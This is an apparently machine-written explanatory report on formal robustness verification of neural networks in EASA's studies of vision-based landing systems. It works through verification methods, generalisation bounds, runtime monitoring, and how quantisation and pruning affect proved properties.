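# Formal robustness analyses in EASA studies of vision-based landing systems

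## A landing network and what it means to verify its robustness

A vision-based landing system uses a camera and a neural network to locate a runway and work out the aircraft's position relative to it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a large set of examples. A formal robustness analysis is an attempt to prove that a small change in the network's input, such as noise from the camera sensor, can cause only a small change in its output. Between 2020 and 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) co-wrote or commissioned four studies on how it might approve neural networks for aviation, and robustness is among the properties they examine.

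Engineers check ordinary flight software largely by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, but a trained weight has no requirement to trace back to, and nobody can tell how a large network will behave by reading its weights. Testing the network on known examples does not guarantee good behaviour on inputs close to them, because a barely altered input can make a network give a wrong answer, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex*. Formal verification addresses that gap with a mathematical proof that a network's output meets a stated property for every input in a stated set, including the inputs that nobody tested.

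### From camera image to aircraft position

A vision-based landing system takes an image from a forward-facing camera and outputs the positions of the runway and the aircraft. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) describe the usual steps. The system finds the runway in the full image, crops the image around it, locates a few reference points of the runway within the crop, and computes the camera's position from those points. Airbus, Boeing, the Swiss company Daedalean and several Chinese research organisations have worked on the problem.

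Both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied Daedalean's system. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes it as guidance for light aircraft on hard-surface runways, by day and in good visibility, with the camera as the only external sensor. During the descent, the system gives the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its sideways and vertical deviations from the planned descent path, with an uncertainty for each number. A radio-based instrument landing system gives pilots similar deviations but needs equipment on the ground.

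The step from image to position can magnify errors. Balduzzi and colleagues note that the altitude estimate depends on the angle between the runway's edges in the image, so a small error in locating a runway corner can cause a large error in altitude. Any limit on how much the network's output may change therefore has to be based on the geometry of the approach and the accuracy that the aircraft needs.

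### Local robustness

Write x for the image, as a list of pixel values, and f(x) for one of the numbers that the network computes from it, say the horizontal position of a runway corner. The network is locally robust at x if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ:  |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

Here x′ is any altered version of the image. The perturbation budget δ is the largest change to the input that the analysis allows, and the tolerance ε is the largest change in the output that the designer will accept. For a camera image, δ is usually a few grey levels out of 255, while ε has the units of the output, such as pixels for a runway corner.

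The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the size of a change by the largest change to any single input value. A bound of δ = 2 grey levels therefore allows every pixel value to shift by up to 2, all at once and in any pattern, which is a reasonable model of sensor noise. The more familiar Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every value in a 512 × 512 colour image shifts by 2 grey levels, the change has a Euclidean length of about 1,774. A Euclidean bound of that size would also allow 16 pixels to go from black to white with the rest unchanged, which the ∞-norm bound excludes. The ∞-norm bound also excludes fog, a dirty lens, a shadow across the threshold and a slightly different viewing angle, all of which alter many pixels by far more than 2 levels.

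For networks that choose among categories, robustness instead means that the top-ranked category stays the same for every x′ in the budget. A landing network mostly outputs positions, so the tolerance form fits it better.

Local robustness does not imply accuracy. A network that returned the same runway position for every image would be locally robust everywhere, with ε = 0, but useless. Average accuracy on a test set, in turn, does not limit the error on images that differ from the test images by even one grey level. If the network's error on a labelled image is e, and the network is locally robust there with tolerance ε, then its error on every altered version of that image is at most e + ε, provided that the alteration does not move the true runway.

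An attack searches, often using the network's gradients, for an x′ within the budget that moves the output as far as possible. If the search finds an x′ that breaks the tolerance, that x′ shows that the network is not robust. If it finds none, the network may be robust or the search may have been too weak, so even many failed attacks do not prove robustness.

The 2024 issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which sets out what the agency expects from applicants, defines the stability of a model by almost the same formula as local robustness: if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε. However, the definition does not specify the norm, and it covers every x in the input space, whereas local robustness fixes one x. A proof of local robustness at one image therefore proves EASA's stability only around that image, while the agency wants stability across the operational design domain (ODD),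 the full range of conditions in which the network is meant to work.

EASA defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under all foreseeable conditions". This covers edge cases, snow and fog, inputs unlike the training data, and adversarial cases, which is where most computer scientists would start. A paper that reports "verified robustness" for perturbations of up to 2 grey levels has therefore shown something close to what EASA calls stability, and very little of what EASA calls robustness. EASA's sense of the word can also differ from that in ISO/IEC standards, according to the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report that EASA commissioned.

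### How a verification tool reaches an answer

Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, puts the task as a maximisation. Give each output number i a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ, and let

g(x′) = maxᵢ max( fᵢ(x′) − uᵢ , lᵢ − fᵢ(x′) ).

The value of g is positive exactly when some output leaves its permitted band. The property holds if the maximum of g over the input region is zero or less, and a single input with g above zero disproves it.

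Finding that maximum is hard because of the network's activation functions. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once every ReLU is fixed as either active (positive input) or inactive (negative input), the network reduces to a linear formula and the maximum is easy to compute. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of these states, and Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

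A network small enough to check by hand shows the main methods at work. It has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5),  y = h₁ − h₂.

At the input (0.5, 0.3), the ReLUs output h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 0.3, so y = −0.1. With δ = 0.1, x₁ can lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ anywhere in [0.2, 0.4]. If y may move by at most ε = 0.25, it must stay within [−0.35, 0.15].

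Interval bound propagation pushes ranges through the network in place of single numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [0, 0.4], and so does h₁. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies in [0.1, 0.5], and so does h₂. Subtracting the ranges gives y in [−0.5, 0.3], which extends beyond the permitted band at both ends. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The resulting range is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every output the network can produce but also some that it cannot. For y to reach 0.3, h₁ would have to be 0.4, which needs x₁ = 0.6, while h₂ would have to be 0.1, which needs x₁ = 0.4. The result therefore neither proves nor disproves the requirement.

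Linear relaxation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. In this example both ReLUs stay active over the whole region, so they can be replaced by their arguments:

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) = 0.5 − 2x₂.

The input x₁ cancels, so the exact range of y is [−0.3, 0.1]. The output moves by at most 0.2, so the requirement was true all along.

The relaxation becomes approximate when a ReLU may be either active or inactive. This happens to h₁ with a wider budget of δ = 0.15, because x₁ − x₂ then ranges over [−0.1, 0.5]. The method bounds h₁ between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, h₁ ≤ (5/6)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1), and the lower one can be h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂. With these lines the method finds y in [−0.4, 0.25], while the true range is [−0.4, 0.2]. If the lower line is h₁ ≥ 0 instead, the lower bound on y drops to −0.6. The strongest current tools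 optimise the slope of the lower line.

| Method | Range of y, δ = 0.1 | Range of y, δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | [−0.5, 0.3] | [−0.6, 0.5] |
| Linear relaxation | [−0.3, 0.1] | [−0.4, 0.25] |
| Exact | [−0.3, 0.1] | [−0.4, 0.2] |

Exact search removes the remaining slack by checking cases separately. With δ still at 0.15 and a tolerance of 0.32, y must stay within [−0.42, 0.22]. The relaxation's upper bound of 0.25 is too high to prove this. Branch and bound splits the problem in two. Where h₁ is active, y = 0.5 − 2x₂, which lies in [−0.4, 0.2]. Where h₁ is inactive, y = 0.5 − x₁ − x₂, and the split adds the condition x₁ ≤ x₂, which keeps y within [−0.4, −0.2]. Both halves satisfy the requirement, so it holds. Without the added condition, the lower bound in the inactive half would be −0.6 and the proof would fail. Enforcing such conditions efficiently is one of the main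 advances in the tool α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for verification tools in 2025.

Mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, does the same work with switches. Take an undecided ReLU with output h and an input z between l (negative) and u (positive). The tool gives it a switch a that must be 0 or 1, and imposes four conditions:

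h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions reduce to the sloping upper line of the linear relaxation, so the approximate and exact methods are closely related.

A third exact method uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has any solution. Here the conditions describe a failure, meaning an x′ within the budget whose output breaks the tolerance. If they have no solution, the network is robust at that input. Katz and colleagues built their solver, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear conditions. Reluplex lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the broken conditions one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only occasionally. In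 their experiments, many ReLUs never needed a split.

A verification tool can give three answers. "Proved" means that the property holds for every input in the region. "Violated" means that the tool found a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. With δ = 0.15 and the original tolerance of 0.25, the input (0.5, 0.15) is a counterexample because it gives y = 0.2, which is 0.3 away from −0.1. "Unknown" means that the tool's bounds were too loose or its time ran out, so it isn't evidence for or against the property. Interval propagation returned "unknown" above for a requirement that was true.

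A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always proves or disproves the property, given enough time. Interval propagation and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. Exact search is sound and complete in theory. In practice, a complete method may return "unknown" when it reaches a time limit, and rounding errors can undermine soundness unless the tool accounts for them. According to its developers, PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, accounts for rounding errors and is complete for ReLU networks.

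Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. When two tools disagreed, the organisers required the tool that reported a violation to justify its answer, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof can't be checked this quickly, so anyone who relies on it also has to trust the tool that produced it.

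Most tools now combine the methods, starting with the one that needs the least computation. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first samples inputs in search of a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a coarse over-approximation, then a tighter one, and finally runs an exact analysis where possible.

### The problem of scale

The first networks of a useful size that researchers tested with tools of this kind came from aviation. Katz and colleagues used 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input, describing the speed and course of the drone and a nearby aircraft. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations, and the tool succeeded only because it could skip nearly all of them.

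EASA describes the input to Daedalean's landing system as a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is 786,432 numbers, more than 157,000 times as many as ACAS Xu takes. In the version that flew in 2021, the network that extracts the runway's geometry received a crop of 128 × 128 pixels, which is still 49,152 numbers.

Large inputs make verification harder in several ways. Loose bounds can be tightened by cutting the input region into pieces and bounding each piece separately. Halving every range once gives 32 pieces for five inputs, which is easy to handle, but 2 to the power 786,432 for the image. Perturbations also add up inside the network. If a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and each input may shift by δ, the sum may shift by up to δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a unit that draws on thousands of pixels can have a wide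 range even when δ is tiny. As ranges widen, more ReLUs become undecided and exact search has more cases to try. The toy network has no undecided ReLUs at δ = 0.1, one at 0.15 and two at 0.2. Reported proofs for image networks therefore need to be read together with their perturbation budgets, since a proof at 1 grey level may be feasible where a proof at 4 is not.

Tools have improved a great deal since 2017, and much of the gain comes from running linear relaxations on graphics processors. The 2025 competition included image classifiers as well as the ACAS Xu networks. Size is still a constraint, however. EASA's page for its 2023 study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace lists high-dimensional models as a topic for further research. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV's developers have added a statistical method for larger networks and inputs, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

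Faster tools would still not extend a proof about one image to all images. For a network with five inputs, a tool can cover entire ranges of flight conditions. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that one such network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. A comparable proof for images would have to cover every picture the camera could take on an approach. Checking boxes of plus or minus 2 grey levels one at a time cannot cover that set, and nobody has a simple formula that describes it. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) identified two central obstacles to verifying vision-based landing. There was no mathematical model linking the aircraft's position to the camera image, and tools could reason only about simple input-output robustness.

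Only the first of EASA's four studies, written with Daedalean in 2020, concerns landing. Of the other three, one deals with detecting air traffic, one with predicting bearing wear, and one with speech transcription, aircraft inspection and collision avoidance.

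## The 2020 EASA and Daedalean study of a landing network

EASA and Daedalean studied the landing system from July 2019 to March 2020 in a project called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). The project aimed to "examine the challenges posed by the use of neural networks in aviation", as quoted in the follow-up project's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). The first project's full report was 135 pages long, and EASA published a 104-page extract. Most of the discussion applied to any network that learns from labelled examples, with the landing system as the worked case. When EASA announced the report, it noted that the partners had made "certain assumptions" and that it still had to generalise their findings.

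This section is based on EASA's later descriptions of the project: the landing annex of its 2024 concept paper, the opening chapter of the follow-up report, and slides from November 2020. The annex also uses a report that Daedalean wrote for the FAA about a later year of work on the same system, so it describes some work done after the 2020 study.

### The landing system

A camera on the aircraft's nose takes pictures. Ordinary software prepares each one, a neural network analyses it, and other ordinary software tracks the runway from frame to frame and smooths the results. A cockpit display shows the guidance to the pilot.

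EASA's annex splits this work into 22 functions, and the neural network performs only two of them. It locates the runway in the full image and extracts the runway's geometry from the cropped image. People marked the four runway corners in every training image. Ordinary software does the rest, including calculating the position and filtering positions over time. Every output comes with an uncertainty and a validity flag, which shows whether the number is fit for use.

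The annex proposes different metrics for the network's two functions. For the yes-or-no question of whether a runway is present, it proposes precision (the share of reported runways that are real) and recall (the share of real runways that the network reports). For the box drawn around the runway, it proposes the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the ratio of the predicted and true boxes' overlap to the total area they cover. A robustness property would need the category form for the yes-or-no answer and the tolerance form for the box and the corners.

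The annex defines the network's input space as the 512 × 512 colour images that this particular camera can capture over a given region under specified conditions. Those conditions include altitude, descent angle, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image.

Both the 2020 study and the FAA report mainly considered a system that advises the pilot but does not steer the aircraft. EASA still assumed that it could contribute to failure conditions up to "Hazardous", the second most severe category in aviation safety assessment. Connecting the system to an autopilot would make its failures more dangerous.

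### The W-shaped process

Aircraft developers traditionally follow a V-shaped sequence. On the way down, they break the requirements for a whole system into requirements for its components. On the way up, they check the components, and then the system, against those requirements. This leaves a gap for a trained network, whose behaviour comes from data and training as well as from code. EASA and Daedalean filled the gap with extra steps for data and learning, which turn the V into a W. As Cima and colleagues describe them, the steps are:

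1. Developers set requirements for the learned component, using the existing standard for aircraft systems.
2. They collect, label and process the data, and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the performance measures, the candidate network designs, the rule for selecting among them, and the training hardware and software.
4. They train the candidates on the training set, compare them on the validation set, and repeat until they have a best model.
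5. They measure that model on the test set, work out what performance they can guarantee on new data, and pass the failure cases to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted model's running time, memory use and accuracy.
8. They check independently that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data matches the requirements.
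9. They verify the component against its requirements.

Cima and colleagues corrected one point in the 2020 text, whose wording they call "somewhat misleading". The loop of training and comparison takes place entirely within step 4 and does not use the test set. If developers evaluate several models on the test set, they have to control the process carefully, or the guarantee from step 5 no longer holds.

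A robustness analysis belongs in step 5, and again in step 7 if the conversion has changed the network's calculations. The follow-up study addressed the step 7 case.

### What EASA recorded about robustness

EASA's concept paper has separate objectives for the learning algorithm and the trained model. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data or the training process do not produce a very different network. According to EASA's annex, the developers trained the landing network repeatedly on varied subsets of the data and checked that the resulting models scored about the same. They also examined the network's performance during training to rule out large oscillations and overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples. These checks do not show how the network responds to changes in an image, because ten training runs can produce networks with the same average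 score that all fail when the same few pixels change.

For the trained model, the concept paper has one objective on stability under small input changes and another on robustness in adverse conditions. The annex addresses both objectives with the same two pieces of work, which come from the FAA report.

One is a set of saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the network's output. They can reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a building beside one particular runway, but they don't bound how much the output can change. Each map also describes only one image, and a pixel's influence can differ in slightly different images. In the earlier two-input example, a saliency map at (0.5, 0.3) would show that x₁ has no influence, because the output there is 0.5 − 2x₂. But the region with δ = 0.2 also contains (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.5), which differ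 only in x₁ and have outputs of −0.5 and −0.3.

The other is a sensitivity analysis, which quantifies how errors in the network's output affect the estimate of the aircraft's position. A robustness proof would establish a bound on how much a change in the image can alter the network's output. An engineer needs both to calculate the altitude error that camera noise could cause, but the annex contains only the sensitivity analysis.

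The annex gives no solver, δ or ε for the landing network, and does not mention adversarial examples. It lists "model robustness and stability metrics, and acceptable levels" among the things an applicant should fix before training, but gives no levels for this system. Cima and colleagues list the 2020 study's main results as the W-shaped process, the work on generalisation, and a method for including neural networks in safety assessments, and mention no proof about the network. Judging by these sources, EASA and Daedalean did not formally verify the landing network in the 2020 study. They relied on generalisation, and EASA (2020) calls the generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance in a slide.

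### Generalisation bounds

A network that does well on its training images may do worse on new ones. A generalisation bound limits the difference, with a stated probability of being right. Let d measure the flexibility of the network design, N be the number of training images, and δc be the allowed chance that the bound fails. (δc has nothing to do with the perturbation budget δ.) A classic bound, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis (VC), states in one common form that, with probability at least 1 − δc,

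error rate on new images ≤ error rate on training images + √((d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δc))/N).

The error rate here is the share of images that the network gets wrong. For runway corners, an image can count as wrong if a predicted corner is more than a set number of pixels from its true position.

The VC dimension d is the largest number of images that networks of the given design can label with every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The bound depends on d because training selects a network that does well on the N images. A network fixed in advance would rarely do well on them by luck, but some of a great many candidates will, so the bound has to hold for all the candidates at once. The number of different answer patterns they can produce on 2N images grows roughly like (2N/d)ᵈ, and its logarithm is the first term under the root.

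With d = 10,000, N = 1,000,000 and δc = 0.01, the first term is 10,000 × ln 200, about 52,983, and the second is ln 100, about 4.6. Dividing their sum by N and taking the square root gives 0.23. Even if the network made no mistakes on a million training images, the bound would allow an error rate of up to 23% on new ones.

| VC dimension d | Training images N | Bound (δc = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.23 |
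| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 0.23 |

The result depends almost entirely on the ratio of N to d. Cutting the permitted chance of failure, δc, from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises the first entry by less than 0.0001. In ReLU networks, d is typically at least as large as the number of weights, and image networks often have millions of weights. Once d exceeds N, a network of that design can fit even random labels on some sets of N images, so a perfect training score does not show that it will work on new images. To bring the bound down to 0.01 with d = 1,000,000, the developers would need about 124 billion images, which a camera recording 30 frames a second would take about 130 years to collect.

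The landing project therefore needed another kind of guarantee. EASA's annex describes the landing system's approach as a combination of "complexity-based" and "evaluation-based" guarantees, and refers to the 2020 study for a broad survey of methods. The VC bound is complexity-based because it follows from the flexibility of the design. An evaluation-based guarantee comes from measuring the trained network on images not used in its training.

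The evaluation-based calculation gives a much smaller gap. Because the network is fixed before the test, there is only one candidate, and d drops out of the formula. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a gap of √(ln(1/δc)/(2N)), where N is now the number of test images. For 10,000 test images and δc = 0.01, the gap is about 0.015. This also explains the correction about the test set. If the developers try 100 finished models on it and keep the best, δc has to be shared among 100 candidates and the gap grows to 0.021. If they look at the test results, adjust the training and try again, the formula no longer applies, because the candidates now depend on the test images.

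The 0.015 figure also holds only if the test images are independent samples from the conditions in which the system will fly. Consecutive video frames of one approach are nearly identical, so they are not independent. If the 10,000 images came from 500 approaches and each approach counted as only one sample, the gap would be about 0.07. The annex shows that the developers took some care over this by dividing the data by runway and by landing, so that the test set would not consist only of runways the network had already seen. People outside the training group prepared the test set.

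Even a perfect test result cannot establish the low failure rates that aviation requires. If a system has no failures in N independent trials, its failure rate is below about 4.6/N with 99% confidence. Designers of large aeroplanes usually have to show that a hazardous failure condition occurs less than once in ten million flight hours, and the limits for light aircraft are looser. Showing a rate of one in ten million per trial would take about 46 million trials without a failure. Any argument for the landing system therefore has to rely on more than its network's accuracy.

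### Average error and the worst image nearby

A generalisation bound limits the error rate over the images the system is likely to receive, weighted by how often they occur. Local robustness concerns the worst image within the perturbation budget, however rare. A network can therefore have a very low average error and still perform badly on some slightly altered version of every image.

Suppose a network is correct on every image except those in which 40 particular pixel values follow one fixed pattern of odd and even numbers. Sensor noise makes each value odd or even roughly at random, so the pattern appears about once in 2⁴⁰ (1.1 trillion) frames, or once in more than 1,100 years of continuous video at 30 frames a second. The average error rate is below one in a trillion, and no realistic test set would expose the fault. Yet changing at most 40 pixel values by one grey level each turns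 any image into one the network gets wrong, so the network is not locally robust anywhere, even at δ = 1.

Real networks don't have such a simple flaw, but the example shows why no amount of test data can replace a proof about the neighbourhood of an image. An engineer might still accept the flaw if random noise is the only source of small changes. A failure that occurs once in a thousand years is then acceptable, and the average is the right thing to measure. The worst case matters when the changes aren't random, such as when an attacker has access to the image data or the software that prepares the image has a flaw.

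### Filtering and monitoring

According to Cima and colleagues, the 2020 study discussed how generalisation guarantees, together with filtering and runtime monitoring (checks during the flight that reject suspect inputs or outputs), would fit into a safety assessment. EASA and Daedalean did not expect the network to be safe on its own. This is relevant to the concern that the network may misread an image very similar to one it reads correctly, because a single wrong frame among hundreds does little harm if the rest of the system ignores it.

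Filtering works by combining many frames. Suppose each frame has a 1% chance of giving a wrong position, independently of the others. In ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second, the chance of at least one wrong frame is 95%. If the system instead reports the median of the latest nine positions, that median can be wrong only if at least five of the nine are, and the chance of that is about 1.2 in 100 million. The median is only a simple stand-in for the landing system's filter, but EASA's annex also claims that the filter keeps error probabilities from accumulating over time.

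The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. If low sun instead affects 1% of approaches and makes every frame of them wrong, the average error rate per frame is still 1%, but the filter fails on one approach in a hundred. A generalisation bound for single frames cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

Camera noise is close to the favourable case, because most of it changes from frame to frame. Some of it persists, such as a sensor's fixed pattern of slightly brighter and darker pixels, although the runway moves across that pattern during the approach. Far from the runway, consecutive images are so alike that if the network is very sensitive at one of them, it is probably sensitive at the next few dozen. To rely on the filter, developers would need evidence about how long errors last as well as how often they occur. The annex describes requirements for the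 model in terms of errors over sequences of frames, which calls for this kind of evidence.

The landing system has six monitoring functions, meant to catch persistent failures. They include checking the sensors and the characteristics of the image, and signalling the pilot to abandon the landing. When the system detects an unfamiliar image or estimates a high uncertainty, it disables its outputs. To recognise unfamiliar images, the 2020 study used ODIN, a 2018 method. ODIN adjusts the image very slightly to raise the network's top score, rescales the scores, and classifies the image as unfamiliar if the top score is still low.

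Such a detector is suited to catching fog, or a kind of airfield that the training data lacks. It is unlikely to catch the failures that local robustness concerns, because an image that differs from a familiar one by one or two grey levels is itself familiar by almost any measure. The uncertainty estimate has a related weakness. Part of it comes from the same network as the runway geometry, so a small change to the image that moves a predicted corner may also make the network report too little uncertainty. Developers could state a robustness property for the uncertainty output too, but the annex has none.

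A check is more convincing if it does not depend on the network's own confidence. The four runway corners give eight image coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If the runway's dimensions are known, a badly placed corner will therefore usually make the eight coordinates inconsistent. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) combines predicted uncertainties for the runway's reference points with an algorithm that detects outliers among them. A consistency check can still miss an error that shifts all the corners together to where they would appear from a different aircraft position.

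The reply is therefore strong for isolated errors but weaker for errors that last or that leave the runway's shape plausible. EASA's annex optimistically assumes that the landing system can fully meet the learning assurance objectives, including the stability of the trained model, and concludes that the system needs no additional layer of protection.

### Choosing a tolerance without requirements

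Without complete requirements for the system and its components, a formal analysis added to the 2020 study would have had no basis for choosing ε. This problem would have arisen before that of the network's size. EASA notes in the annex that these requirements "were not explicitly captured" in either the 2020 study or the FAA project, because of their limited scope, and that they would be central to a real assessment.

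A simplified calculation shows what the requirements would have to specify. If a level camera is at height h above the extended centreline of a runway of width w, each runway edge in the image makes an angle θ with the centreline, where tan θ = w/(2h). The height is therefore h = w/(2 tan θ). In this example, the runway is 30 m wide and 1,500 m long, and the aircraft is 60 m up and 1,200 m before the start of the runway. If the camera's focal length is equivalent to 4,000 pixels, the near corners appear 50 pixels to either side of the centreline and 200 pixels below the horizon. The far corners appear about 22 pixels to either side and 89 below.

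If every corner coordinate may be wrong by one pixel, the calculated height can be anywhere between 55.0 m and 65.8 m. Keeping the height error within 3 m requires each coordinate to be within about 0.53 pixels of its true value, or about 0.10 pixels at twice the height and distance. A real system fits all the corner coordinates together and may tolerate larger errors, but its tolerance will still depend on the aircraft's position. A single ε for the whole approach would be too strict near the runway or too loose far from it, unless the accuracy requirement relaxes with distance.

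The network's ordinary error uses up part of the tolerance. If a corner is already 0.4 pixels off on the unaltered image, only 0.13 of the 0.53 pixels remain for the effect of noise, and a verification tool should use that remainder as ε. Choosing ε therefore requires a limit on the height error at each point of the approach, a way to convert that limit into pixels, and a measurement of the network's error. The sensitivity analysis in the FAA report is relevant to the conversion, but the limit has to come from the requirements that the two projects left out.

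The perturbation budget δ likewise needs to be based on a specification of the camera's noise. It also depends on the software between the camera and the network. According to the annex, the developers converted the raw images in their data sets to 8-bit colour and sometimes enhanced the brightness and contrast. If this processing doubles the contrast, noise of 2 grey levels at the sensor becomes 4 at the network's input, and a proof for δ = 2 covers noise only up to half that size.

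## The 2021 follow-up study and whether verified properties survive deployment

EASA and Daedalean ran a second project, CoDANN II, from July 2020 to May 2021. EASA's first stated aim was to investigate topics that the 2020 study had left out, including how a network is moved from the computers used to train it to the one on the aircraft. This matters for formal verification because a robustness proof applies to one exact mathematical function, and engineers usually change that function when preparing the network for the aircraft.

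The worked example is a system that detects other aircraft, not a landing system. Ordinary software cuts a 12-megapixel camera image into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. A neural network draws a box around each aircraft it finds and gives it a category and a confidence value, and tracking software links the boxes across successive frames. The system either advises the pilot or feeds an autonomous flight computer. In the autonomous case, Cima and colleagues rate an unannounced loss of traffic alerts while another aircraft is on a collision course as catastrophic, the most severe category.

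The published report gives no robustness result, solver, perturbation budget or output tolerance for this network. It lists robustness, with generalisation and explainability, among the properties of a trained model that developers may need to carry over to the aircraft. The public version omits, for confidentiality, five sections on the traffic detector. Their titles concern tracking, system integration and safety assessment, so they are unlikely to contain a robustness proof.

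### From trained model to inference model

The trained model is the network as it exists after training, and the inference model is the version converted to run on the aircraft's computer. Developers typically export the trained model to a neutral file format, which a compiler then turns into instructions for the aircraft's hardware. Cima and colleagues warn that an operation with the same name can behave differently on the training computer and the aircraft's computer, for example because the implementations handle unusual cases differently.

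Rounding can also make a result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network adds thousands of numbers in each layer, and a parallel processor may add them in a different order from the training computer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes how an attacker could exploit this with a network that passes verification but misbehaves in one deployment environment.

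In January 2024, Cima and colleagues added an appendix on graphics processors that Daedalean had at first kept confidential. The appendix shows how hard it can be to find out what the hardware does. Makers of graphics processors treat the details of scheduling and internal software as trade secrets, so Daedalean prefers field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the developer configures. Neural network software often tries many versions of an operation on a graphics processor and keeps the fastest. Developers can fix that choice in advance, but they would still have little documentation to support a claim about how the chip carries out the operation.

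### Quantisation

Training software usually stores numbers in 32-bit floating-point form. Quantisation replaces them with integers of fewer bits, often 8, which take less memory and power to process. In the most common scheme, the developer divides a range from α to β into equal steps of size

s = (β − α)/(2ⁿ − 1),

where n is the number of bits, and rounds each number to the nearest step.

The two-input network from the first section shows how rounding can break a proved property. Around the input (0.5, 0.3), with δ = 0.1, its output y = h₁ − h₂ moves by at most 0.2, which satisfies a tolerance of 0.25. If the developer stores h₁ and h₂ in 2 bits, they range from 0 to 0.75 in steps of 0.25. At (0.5, 0.3), the values 0.2 and 0.3 both round to 0.25, so y becomes 0. At (0.5, 0.4), h₁ = 0.1 rounds to 0 and h₂ = 0.4 rounds to 0.5, so y becomes −0.5. The quantised output moves by 0.5, twice the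 tolerance.

Two bits is an extreme choice, but *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) notes that quantisation can amplify input perturbations in general, even when it reduces accuracy only slightly. The choice of range can also cause errors. In static quantisation, the developer sets the range by running sample images through the network. If a later image produces a value outside that range, the software cuts it off at the limit. With a limit of 0.75, a value of 0.95 becomes 0.75, and the error of 0.2 can be many times the size of a step. Dynamic quantisation recalculates the range for each input, which takes extra computation. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding so that the network adapts to it.

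### Pruning

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. The developer scores the weights, removes those with the lowest scores, trains the network further to recover its accuracy, and often repeats the cycle.

If a unit computes 0.9a + 0.4b + 0.02c from inputs between 0 and 1, deleting the smallest weight changes its result by at most 0.02. If further training then moves the other weights to 0.93 and 0.38, the new result differs from the original by 0.03a − 0.02b − 0.02c, which lies between −0.04 and 0.03. In a deep network, these differences pass through later layers and can switch ReLUs on or off, so nobody can work out the total difference by hand. Cima and colleagues expect the gap between the pruned and original models to widen with each cycle of pruning and retraining.

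Average accuracy may not reveal differences between the original network and the deployed one. In one experiment they cite, pruning cut about 30% of the arithmetic in an image classifier, and its error rate fell slightly, from 6.75% to 6.60%. Those figures do not show whether the pruned network gave the same answer as the original on any particular image.

### Which conditions preserve a worst-case guarantee

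Write f for the trained model and q for the converted one. Cima and colleagues list conditions that developers might require of a conversion, from strongest to weakest:

1. Pointwise equality: q(x) = f(x) for every input x.
2. Pointwise closeness: q(x) and f(x) differ by less than a small tolerance η for every input x.
3. Closeness on average: over the inputs expected in operation, q and f agree with high probability, or their expected difference is less than η.

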